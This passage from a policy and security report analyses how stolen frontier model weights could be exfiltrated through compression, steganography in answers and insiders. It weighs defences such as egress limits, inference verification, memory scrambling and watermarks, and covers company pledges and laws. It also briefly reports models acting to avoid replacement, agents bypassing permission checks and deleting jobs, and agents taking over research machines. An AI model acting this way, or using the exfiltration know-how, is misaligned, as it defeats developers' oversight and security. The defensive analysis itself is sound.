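| 10 gigabytes | 200 days | 12.5 days | 1.25 days |
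| 100 megabytes | 20,000 days (55 years) | 1,250 days (3.4 years) | 125 days |
| 3 megabytes | 1,800 years | 114 years | 11 years |

Three megabytes a day is about 1,000 pages of plain text, enough for 50 researchers to read 20 pages each of the model's answers. A laboratory that only wanted to question its model could work under such a limit, although a company with millions of customers could not.

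The table assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance every day, leaving none for the researchers, and that nobody notices. A real theft under the same limit should take longer. But the limit has to cover all exits combined. If a developer allows each of 20 servers 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls them all can take out 200 gigabytes a day and finish in 10 days without compressing the weights.

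A slow theft also gives the developer more chances to catch it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. They set *p* at 0.1 per cent, which means a 12.5-day theft succeeds almost 99 per cent of the time, a 200-day theft 82 per cent, and a 1,250-day theft 29 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is a guess, based on the idea that attackers would keep their activity low enough to stay hidden. It isn't absurdly pessimistic, since an intruder facing that risk would have a 69 per cent chance of going undetected for a year, and F5's intruders did so for about that long. At a daily chance of 1 per cent, the 1,250-day theft would almost certainly fail.

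A limit would also have given staff more time in a case like OpenAI's in July 2026, when they took more than five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping the tests. A thief who used a whole day's allowance of 10 gigabytes in those hours would have had 0.5 per cent of a 2-terabyte model, or 8 per cent with 16-fold compression, and part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

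### How small a thief can make the file

Developers compress their own models, often by up to fourfold, but they need the smaller version to run quickly. A thief can unpack the stolen file and retrain the model to repair the damage before running it. Brown and colleagues tested how much further this lets a thief compress the weights. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook, restored the model to full size, and trained it a little more. They measured the damage mainly with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

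| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper's "16-fold" compression is the 1.15-bit result for the smaller model, which is closer to 14-fold. Correcting the figure would raise 12.5 days to about 14, a small change that matters less than the loss of quality. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but it became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its uncertainty about the next word fragment rose from the equivalent of 27 equally likely choices to 40.

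The larger model fared much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model was harder to compress or just needed more retraining. At three bits per weight, their method did no better on the larger model than an existing technique designed for running models efficiently.

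The 160-fold figure comes from Llama-3-70B. The compressed weights stayed close to the originals at a tenth of a bit each, but Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations on that model because they lacked the computing power. Weights can be close on average and still differ in ways that ruin the output. Within one family of models, they found that the error shrank as the models grew, so a trillion-weight model may compress better than the smaller ones they tested. None of the tests covers the long, difficult tasks that someone would steal a frontier model to do, and a model's multiple-choice score could survive compression better than its ability to carry out a cyberattack.

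The need for retraining is unlikely to deter a thief. The billion tokens were about 0.01 per cent of the smaller model's original training data, and they came from public datasets, so a thief would not need the developer's own data. If the same share were enough for GPT-4, which cost $78 million to train by the estimate Nevo cited, the repair would cost around $11,000. Even if a frontier model needed a hundred times as much, a state or a large criminal group could pay for it.

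A cautious developer should therefore plan for at least 16-fold compression and choose a limit that would still be low enough if the real figure were several times higher. At 100 megabytes a day, the weights would be fairly safe from a thief who could compress them 16-fold, but one who could compress them 160-fold would need only about four months to copy them out. The limit of 3 megabytes a day would be low enough in both cases.

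### What compression does to a theft through customers' answers

Brown and colleagues also applied compression to a hypothetical theft from a company with 100 million daily users. The intruder controls the server running the model and up to 200,000 of its user accounts, and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to those accounts. The model has 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes at two bytes each.

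Under the paper's assumptions, 0.6 gigabytes can leave each day if users receive only text. The theft would then take 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1 per cent, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If the average user also receives one picture a day, compression would cut the theft from about 118 days to less than four. These figures probably overstate how much 32-fold compression would help the thief, since the smaller model lost eight points on MMLU when compressed 28-fold.

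The estimate also uses the same daily chance of detection however much data the thief moves, and it leaves out the chance that staff would notice the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines. This route would not work against a study-only model, because the developer has no customers among whom an intruder could hide 200,000 accounts.

### Changing the weights to protect them

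Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. In the first, they trained a small model to make its weights less similar to one another, because compression exploits similarity. This made the model 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. A theft that took 12.5 days would then take at most 13.75 days, a delay too short to justify much effort.

The second, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Some parts of a model depend only on the product of two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. The developer can replace these with *AR* and *R*⁻¹*B*, where *R* is a reversible transformation. The product is still *AB*, so the model gives the same answers. The hope is that a thief who copies *A* on Monday and *B* on Friday, after the developer has changed *R*, will have two pieces that don't fit together.

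The weakness of this defence is that something has to stay constant for the model to keep working, and a thief can use it to line the pieces up again. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer with few resources, though restoring a whole model proved much harder. The defence may slow an attacker down, but relying on it would be unwise.

Among the defenses, the researchers favored watermarking, a hidden marking of the weights that Mistral said it had used on its leaked model. Their mark recorded a copy's time and place of origin in 128 bits, took a tenth of a second to compute, and stayed fully readable after they retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. Their own compression method discards fine detail and then retrains the model on up to a billion tokens, far more than in this test, so a thief who used it might erase the mark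 without trying to.

Watermarks suit a study-only model with only a handful of copies, because the developer can mark each one differently and find out which was stolen. But the developer would first have to obtain the stolen copy, which an intelligence agency would keep hidden. Even a perfect watermark would only help explain a theft after it happened.

### Checking a model's answers for hidden weights

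Steganography is the hiding of data in ordinary-looking messages. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect it when an intruder has taken over the server that writes a model's answers. One of them works at Anthropic, which could use such a system.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore run the model again and get nearly the same answer. An intruder who wants an answer to carry hidden data has to change some of its tokens, and the second run will expose many of the changes. The system works in three steps:

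1. The developer records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
2. A separate, well-guarded server takes a random sample from the log and runs the model on it again. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it.
3. The server estimates how likely an honest run was to produce each token and flags the unlikely ones for the security team.

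The second run isn't identical to the first, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can vary with how busy the machine is. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, only one continuation appeared at about 95 per cent of points in the answers. At most of the others, there were two. With a Llama model on their own machine, only one continuation appeared at 99.8 per cent of points.

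An intruder can still hide data wherever more than one token would pass the check. If *k* tokens would pass, the choice among them can carry at most log₂*k* bits, so one permitted token carries nothing, two carry one bit, and a free choice from the whole vocabulary carries about 16. Rinberg and colleagues added up these amounts for answers to 500 prompts from each of four open-weight models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best result they highlight, the total was less than 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked intruder could send. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model with a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

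Nobody tried to beat the system in this experiment, so the slowdown is a calculated limit. The calculation is conservative in assuming that a thief could use every available bit, which would be hard in practice. But the prompts came from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that leave the model more freedom.

The false alarm rate is also unclear, because it is given as below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the introduction. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. A security team could reasonably investigate only the smaller number.

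A busy company can check only some of its model's answers, but the sample needn't be large. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A developer with a study-only model could check every answer, because 1,000 pages a day is very little work for a machine that can run a frontier model. Checking is harder when researchers alter the model's activations or weights during an experiment, because the second server must repeat the alteration exactly or it will flag answers that carry no hidden data.

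The method also works only if the intruder doesn't control the second server, the log, the seeds or the choice of sample. It covers only the model's answers, and Rinberg and colleagues list several other ways weights could get out, including developers' own tools, backups, and signals in the timing of replies. They recommend limiting outgoing data as well, because their method detects hidden messages but doesn't block them.

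### Protecting weights inside the chips

A developer that rents chips in another company's data centre has to worry about a thief who reads the chips' memory without breaking into the developer's software. Ordinary software stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so the raw memory contents can be enough to rebuild a model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a program that scatters the blocks and keeps moving them, while the software that runs the model can still read them in their usual order.

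Without the scattering program, Jain and colleagues rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Models of 8 to 30 billion weights took longer to load with the program but ran without a measurable slowdown. The researchers say they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible. They tested known attacks, simulating one because they lacked the special hardware, and a thief who knew about the scattering might find a way around it.

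Researchers' tools would work as before with CloakLM, which is useful for a study-only model. But CloakLM assumes that the software running the model is trustworthy, and an intruder who got into that software would also see everything in its usual order. CloakLM therefore wouldn't have stopped intruders like those in OpenAI's research cluster if they had reached the machines that run the model.

Confidential computing deals with some of the same threats through hardware, by running a program in a sealed-off part of the processor that even the machine's administrators can't look into. According to Jain and colleagues, it slows models by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and current Nvidia chips control who may read their memory but don't encrypt its contents. Someone who can physically probe the chip may still be able to read the weights.

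A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device built specifically to guard weights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked its development eighth in importance among projects to improve AI security, four places below confidential computing. Employees of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI companies, co-wrote the agenda.

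Such a module would be most useful if people could run the model without being able to read out its weights. For most uses, that would be a great improvement on today's servers. But a module that only accepted prompts and returned answers would be useless for interpretability. A module for that research would have to let researchers read activations, and perhaps change weights, without letting them copy the model piece by piece.

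### Why interpretability needs to stay inside

If a model has 100 layers and each represents a token with 16,384 two-byte numbers, saving these activations takes about 3.3 megabytes per token. A million tokens, the length of a few long books, would take 3.3 terabytes, which is more than the 2 terabytes of weights. Saving the intermediate steps within each layer would take even more.

With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, researchers could export the activations for about 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. A limit of 100 megabytes would allow about 30 tokens, roughly a sentence, and a limit of 3 megabytes would allow less than one token. A limit high enough to export the activations for a million tokens in a day would also let a thief export the uncompressed weights in less than a day. Activations can also reveal the weights, because part of each layer multiplies its input by a fixed table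 of weights, and a thief with enough matched inputs and outputs can work out the table.

The tools that researchers build from activations are also large. Researchers commonly train a dictionary of features, which are patterns in the activations that seem to stand for recognisable ideas. A dictionary with a million features for one layer of this model would take up about 33 gigabytes, and copying it out under the 100-megabyte limit would take 11 months.

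Under an egress limit, researchers have to analyze the model where its weights are stored. The limit restricts only what goes out, so they can bring in as many prompts, programs and datasets as they like. They can save activations on storage inside the protected system, train their dictionaries on its chips, and take out only the conclusions. Statistics offices already let outside researchers work on confidential records in a similar way, and staff check the results before releasing them.

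A study's conclusions take up little data. A table of 1,000 numbers, each rounded to three digits, carries at most about 1.25 kilobytes of information. A thief would need 100 million such tables to carry out a 2-terabyte model, even after 16-fold compression. Rounding, fixed formats and size limits would therefore do much to prevent theft through reported results, no matter who wrote the analysis program.

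Repeating a calculation would be less useful for checking researchers' programs than for checking a model's answers. If a researcher's program deliberately hides weights in a chart, a second server running the same program will produce the same chart, so the comparison won't reveal the theft. Rinberg and colleagues note a similar gap in their own method, which can't catch a model that outputs its weights as intended behaviour. Somebody has to read the researchers' programs or limit their output to an amount too small to matter.

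Streaming a researcher's remote screen for an eight-hour day would use 18 gigabytes at 5 megabits a second, the rate that Brown and colleagues assume for video. One person working from home could therefore exceed the 10-gigabyte limit without copying a file. The developer could restrict remote users to text or have them come to terminals inside the protected area. Outside researchers could work under the same rules, which would be much safer than sending them the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA.

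Some standard security advice would make this research impossible if a developer applied it everywhere. Rinberg and colleagues suggest turning off raw traces, hiding the model's internal scores and requiring a review of any feature that shows the model's internals. These measures are sensible for a service with customers, but an interpretability researcher needs to see that information. The developer should apply such rules strictly where data leaves the protected system and loosely inside it.

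Protection for model weights is less mature in research than in products. Gekker and colleagues observe that confidential computing projects have focused mainly on running finished models, and they call for extending them to training and research, where intermediate checkpoints also need protection. Until such tools exist, a developer can build much of this protection from isolated machines, a strict limit on outgoing data and people who check results. The developer will also have to buy enough chips and storage for researchers to work inside the isolated system.

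### Thefts that the experiments leave out

The copying-time calculation applies only to data that passes through the limit. An employee who can connect a fast portable drive to the right machine could copy 2 terabytes in about half an hour, and compression would make little difference. Brown and colleagues exclude this case, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude thieves with unrestricted physical access to the hardware. Locked rooms, disabled ports and searches at the door address this kind of theft, but none of these experiments tested those measures.

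An insider may not need to enter the room to steal weights. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a developer uses valid credentials to send a whole checkpoint to outside storage. A limit on outgoing data would slow that transfer only if it covered every machine that held a copy, even of a little-used checkpoint like the one OpenAI found in July 2026. Personnel checks would also help, and Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating them throughout a person's employment.

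Encrypted backups create another gap. A thief who has stolen one from a poorly guarded backup service needs only the key, which may be 32 bytes long, so even the 3-megabyte limit would let it out at once. Keys therefore have to stay in hardware that never reveals them, and backups of a study-only model need as much protection as the original.

Suppliers can undermine all of these defences. The egress limit runs on a supplier's network equipment, the second server runs on a supplier's chips, and CloakLM relies on the chip maker's drivers. If any of these arrives with a hidden flaw, the developer may measure only a small outflow while the weights leave by another route. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that separate teams could run several independent checking servers, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them. A developer could protect the egress limit in a similar way by placing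 two devices from different makers in a row and requiring two people to approve any change to either.

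## What companies promise and laws require for unreleased weights

A security rule that takes effect only when a developer releases a model does not protect a model kept only for study. The largest American developers mostly avoid this problem by tying security in their own policies to what a model can do. California's law explicitly refers to unreleased weights, while the European Union's AI Act exempts models built solely for research. Companies promise little protection against nation-states, and outsiders can rarely check whether companies keep the promises they do make.

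### When a company's duty begins

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has the plainest wording on unreleased models. It ranks capabilities as High or Critical. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". For High, OpenAI promises in the summary only that it won't deploy the model until it has reduced the risks enough, which would require nothing for a model that stays inside the company. But according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the detailed rules require security controls at High too, while some safeguards against misuse depend on whether the model is released outside the company.

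According to the same commentary, OpenAI hadn't yet said how it would respond to a Critical model. That became a practical problem in August 2026, when the company had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was also preparing another version of the framework.

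Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out thresholds in a table. For weapons and automated research, it recommends that a developer show that attackers won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through the developer's products "or via theft of model weights", which covers a model with no product. Another threshold, for misaligned AI, depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access, so a model that researchers only inspect probably wouldn't meet it.

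Google DeepMind also bases its security measures on capability levels, and says it applies them before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development (Google DeepMind, 2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, announced in April 2026, covers capabilities that could cause severe harm through chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In the framework's 2025 predecessor, Meta promised to protect the most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a limit that is hard to apply to a model that earns nothing. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, and it did not make that claim conditional on release.

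A capability trigger works only if somebody measures the capability. A model trained only to predict text may do badly on tests written for agents, but a thief could train it into an agent that does much better. The developer could check for this by training a copy the same way, but a team that keeps the model only for study has little other reason to do so. The weights also exist before the tests are finished, so a developer that waits for the results before tightening security leaves the accumulating checkpoints less protected until then.

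### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, after the third of its AI Safety Levels. It first applied them in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says they are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic does not intend them to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

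Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It changed a footnote that day, eight days before launching Opus 4, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Excluding these insiders is serious for a study-only model because hardly anyone but staff can reach it.

There is also a dispute over who counts as an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them. On this argument, Anthropic's commitment to resist corporate espionage teams should cover teams at its own hosts, which Anthropic probably couldn't stop. Anthropic might still be meeting its commitment if the people at those hosts who could copy the weights count as sophisticated insiders. But then the commitment wouldn't cover theft by some employees of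 other companies, which have their own commercial interests. A developer that kept a study-only model on its own machines would avoid this dispute.

In 2026, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The review criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

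Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry as a whole, and says it can't commit to those recommendations on its own. It recommends that the industry protect models at roughly RAND's SL4 once they can replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. For the first kind of model, its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April 2026.

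### How Anthropic loosened its promise in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Because the commitment covers training, it applies to a study-only model before anyone decides whether to release it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required measures in place before a model reached the next level.

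Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this in February 2026. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay development for safety mainly when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when all its relevant competitors can already make strong arguments that they have contained the risk.

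Competition is a weaker excuse for not delaying a study-only model than for not delaying a product, because the delay would not reduce sales. Anthropic could reply that safety research on outdated models is less useful, so a delay would still do harm. That is a fair point if the research needs the newest model, but a thief would also want the weights because they are the newest. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which leaves the decision with the company.

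### The limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it guards weights. When it introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, and highlighted its limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It hoped eventually to set these limits so low that even an intruder who had badly compromised its systems would struggle to copy a model before anyone noticed.

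The August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls, starting with limits on outbound data. Others require two people to approve access to weights, restrict devices to approved software, and make staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten controls, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that readers can't tell which six.

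Anthropic hasn't published the figure for its egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave its systems. There are sound reasons not to show attackers where security is weak, but the value of an egress limit depends almost entirely on that figure. Without it, outsiders can't work out how long it would take to steal a model's weights.

In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic also said it intended to give researchers good tools that don't expose the weights directly, and to plant fake weights as bait. Both measures would suit a study-only model. Bait should work especially well when only a few people use the model, since hardly anyone would have an innocent reason to open the fake weights.

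### Two agreements at the White House

The oldest of these promises, and one of the most explicit about unreleased models, dates from July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House that included protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They agreed to limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

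The companies' commitment applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a frontier model kept only for study could be covered from the start. The companies agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property and protect them as they would their most valuable trade secrets. But a withheld model with little commercial value could rank low among a company's trade secrets, however dangerous it was to other people.

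On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The auditor could help a great deal if the company let it inspect how withheld models are stored, but it would miss those models if it looked only at products.

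### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses cybersecurity to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

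California's SB 53 doesn't set a security level, so a company could comply by honestly describing modest protections and applying them. The law does make a company's own promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so developers have some reason not to promise too much. In May 2026, OpenAI responded to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a chapter on security.

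SB 53 is weaker once a theft has happened. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But a theft of weights that causes no death or bodily injury doesn't count as one unless it meets another part of the definition. If a foreign agency copied a study-only model and used it for espionage, the developer might not have to report the theft. The law also protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers, so they might reveal a theft that the developer kept hidden.

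Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, developers had to meet the main duties before "deploying" a model, and the definition of deployment left out training and evaluation. A developer that only studied its model could therefore have avoided those duties. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach instead, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

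### The European research exemption

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not cover models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. A model kept only for study is therefore outside the Act, regardless of how dangerous a stolen copy would be.

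Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories commit to securing a model throughout its life, until its weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". Models are exempt if they are weaker than one that anybody can already download. A signatory that stops selling a covered model must still guard it. For a developer such as Anthropic, which has pledged to preserve the weights of its released models, that duty could last as long as the company exists.

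The code is also more specific than most company policies. It calls for a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encryption of stored copies, and a security review of any software that can reach unreleased weights. Signatories choose which attackers to defend against, but they have to consider both insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. METR (2025) drew mainly on the code to write an example framework for an imaginary developer. In one version, the developer meets at least RAND's SL3.

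OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and a complete register should have revealed the little-used checkpoint that the company found only in late July 2026. But the checkpoint came from the family of a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Unless that family shared a base model with something on sale, the exemption may have freed OpenAI from the duty to keep a register covering the checkpoint.

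The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as part of the same model, so the EU AI Act might cover a shelved model if another model from the same run is on the market. It is less clear whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. One of its recitals, which help courts interpret it, suggests that purely internal use usually falls outside the Act, unless the company needs the model to provide a product or its use affects people's rights.

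### The same model in three situations

In the first of three hypothetical cases, a company with $10 billion in annual sales trains a text predictor with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and only the fifty researchers who study it ever use it. The second case is the same, except that the company meant to sell the model and then shelved it. In the third, a well-funded start-up with no sales trains the model for study.

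| Rule | Large company, built for study | Large company, shelved product | Start-up, built for study |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Covered if more powerful than any released model | Same | Not covered unless it signed |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Covered | No duty to publish a framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Covered | Covered | No duty to publish a framework |
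| EU AI Act | Exempt | Probably exempt, unless it shares a base model with a product | Exempt |

The start-up is the most worrying of the three because it also has the least commercial reason to pay for security. California exempted small companies to spare them paperwork, which makes sense for most of them, but a start-up that can pay for 3 × 10²⁶ operations can also afford to write a security plan. Basing the duty on a developer's computing spending instead of its revenue would close this gap.

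The large company's own policy could add to what the law requires. OpenAI's policy would apply if the predictor reached High or Critical capability, and Anthropic's would apply if it crossed one of the thresholds in that policy's table. Neither policy covers a model that the company has wrongly judged to be harmless.

### Whether companies keep their promises

A published policy is evidence only of what a company intends to do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found companies' commitments uneven, and no one outside the companies has published a test of how well any leading developer's weights would withstand a determined attack. The best public evidence of how well the companies protect weights comes from their own admissions.

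Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some unreleased models. The August 2026 edition assesses Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic describes the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Staff use Model 2 for their work, so it isn't a study-only model, but it shows that a withheld model can get a public assessment.

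Anthropic might not have to include a true study-only model under the February version of its policy. The policy requires it to include an internal model if it decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. At a minimum, this applies to any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A predictor that fifty people examine by hand isn't used that way, so its inclusion would depend on Anthropic's judgement. Someone who considered only what the model does inside the company could easily leave it out, although a thief could do far more with it.

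The August report also describes a case where controls didn't cover the people and machines they were meant for. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring didn't catch the problem, and staff discovered it because the jobs were missing. Nothing suggests that the agents accessed any weights. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked them, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

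Over three weeks in February and March 2026, someone from METR, an outside organisation, attacked the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This is evidence that outside tests can find weaknesses, but the monitoring system is different from the defences that stop a person copying a file of weights.

Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, so a company with weak security could pass if it had written its reports on time. A full external review of a Risk Report is required only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company on behalf of its public mission, can also ask for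 one, but thezvi notes that it didn't do so in August. The reviewers would see the caveats on those six controls, but they would be reading the company's account of its security, not trying to break in.

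## Arguments over keeping or deleting the weights when study ends

None of the laws and company policies described so far requires a developer to delete weights it has finished with. Deletion would end the risk of theft if the developer destroyed every copy and nobody had already taken one, but it would also end any chance of learning more from the model. People have argued about this choice mainly in response to Anthropic's 2025 promise to keep its models' weights, and most of them were thinking of models released as products. Some of their arguments are stronger for a model with no users, and others don't apply.

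### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic regularly stops serving old models to customers because serving each one costs money, but storing their weights is cheap by comparison.

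Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving model weights. Some users are attached to particular models. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. In fictional tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement, and the company hoped that models would find a gentler retirement less alarming. Most speculatively, the models might have interests that matter morally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, though he wanted some way for people to keep using old models.

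In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company repeated the pledge but added an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also said it would try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceased to exist. In late November 2026, the commitment was still on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page for customers, which listed six recently retired models. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after its retirement, but in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* it declined to promise the same for other models.

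A model used only in research probably falls outside Anthropic's pledge to keep weights. The pledge doesn't define how much internal use is significant, but "deployed" suggests a model that staff use for their work, as they do with the unreleased Model 2. Fifty researchers examining a text predictor haven't deployed it in the ordinary sense. The later wording covers models "deployed or used significantly internally", which might include one that researchers ran heavily. Neither version mentions earlier checkpoints, so Anthropic could presumably delete those at any time.

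### Häggström's objection

In *On model weight preservation* (2025), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, accepts that Anthropic's reasons for promising to keep its models' weights make a considerable case. But he describes a situation in which keeping the promise could be reckless. In his scenario, Anthropic has been selling a model for some time when someone discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company has to shut it down fast. If it keeps the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise if the case is plausible enough.

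He thinks it plausible because he distrusts the tests developers run before release. A capable model might hide what it can do, and since GPT-4 people have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release.

The argument fits a study-only model even better. A developer that withheld a model because it was dangerous has already made the discovery that Häggström imagines, and no customers lose anything if it deletes the weights. The part about self-copying is weaker, because a stored model can't copy itself out unless someone runs it and it has some route to the outside. Other AI systems could still steal a stored model if they could reach it, and OpenAI's agents took over research machines in July 2026. Even after that, OpenAI encrypted its research prototype instead of deleting it.

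Anthropic's later exception for "extreme cases" would address much of the objection if it covered models too dangerous to keep, but the company hasn't said whether it does.

### What investigators would lose

If a developer publishes a finding about how a study-only model plans ahead and then deletes the model, nobody can check the finding any more. Training another model on the same data wouldn't settle a dispute, because training starts from random numbers, and two runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently inside.

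The developer could invite a second team to repeat the main experiments before deletion. That would catch ordinary errors but not mistakes that only a later method could reveal, and interpretability is young and its methods change quickly. Häggström himself calls the research argument fairly uncontroversial. The argument is less persuasive when the withheld model resembles many others, because researchers can try a new method on an open-weight model of similar design. They need the withheld model mainly to study abilities that open models lack.

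Investigators might also need the weights after a theft. If someone copied them before deletion and nobody noticed, deletion would leave the thief with the only copy. The developer could no longer test what the stolen model can do, look for ways to defend against it, or compare a suspicious file with the original. The developer could safely keep a short digital fingerprint of the file, but that would identify only an exact copy, not one the thief had compressed or retrained.

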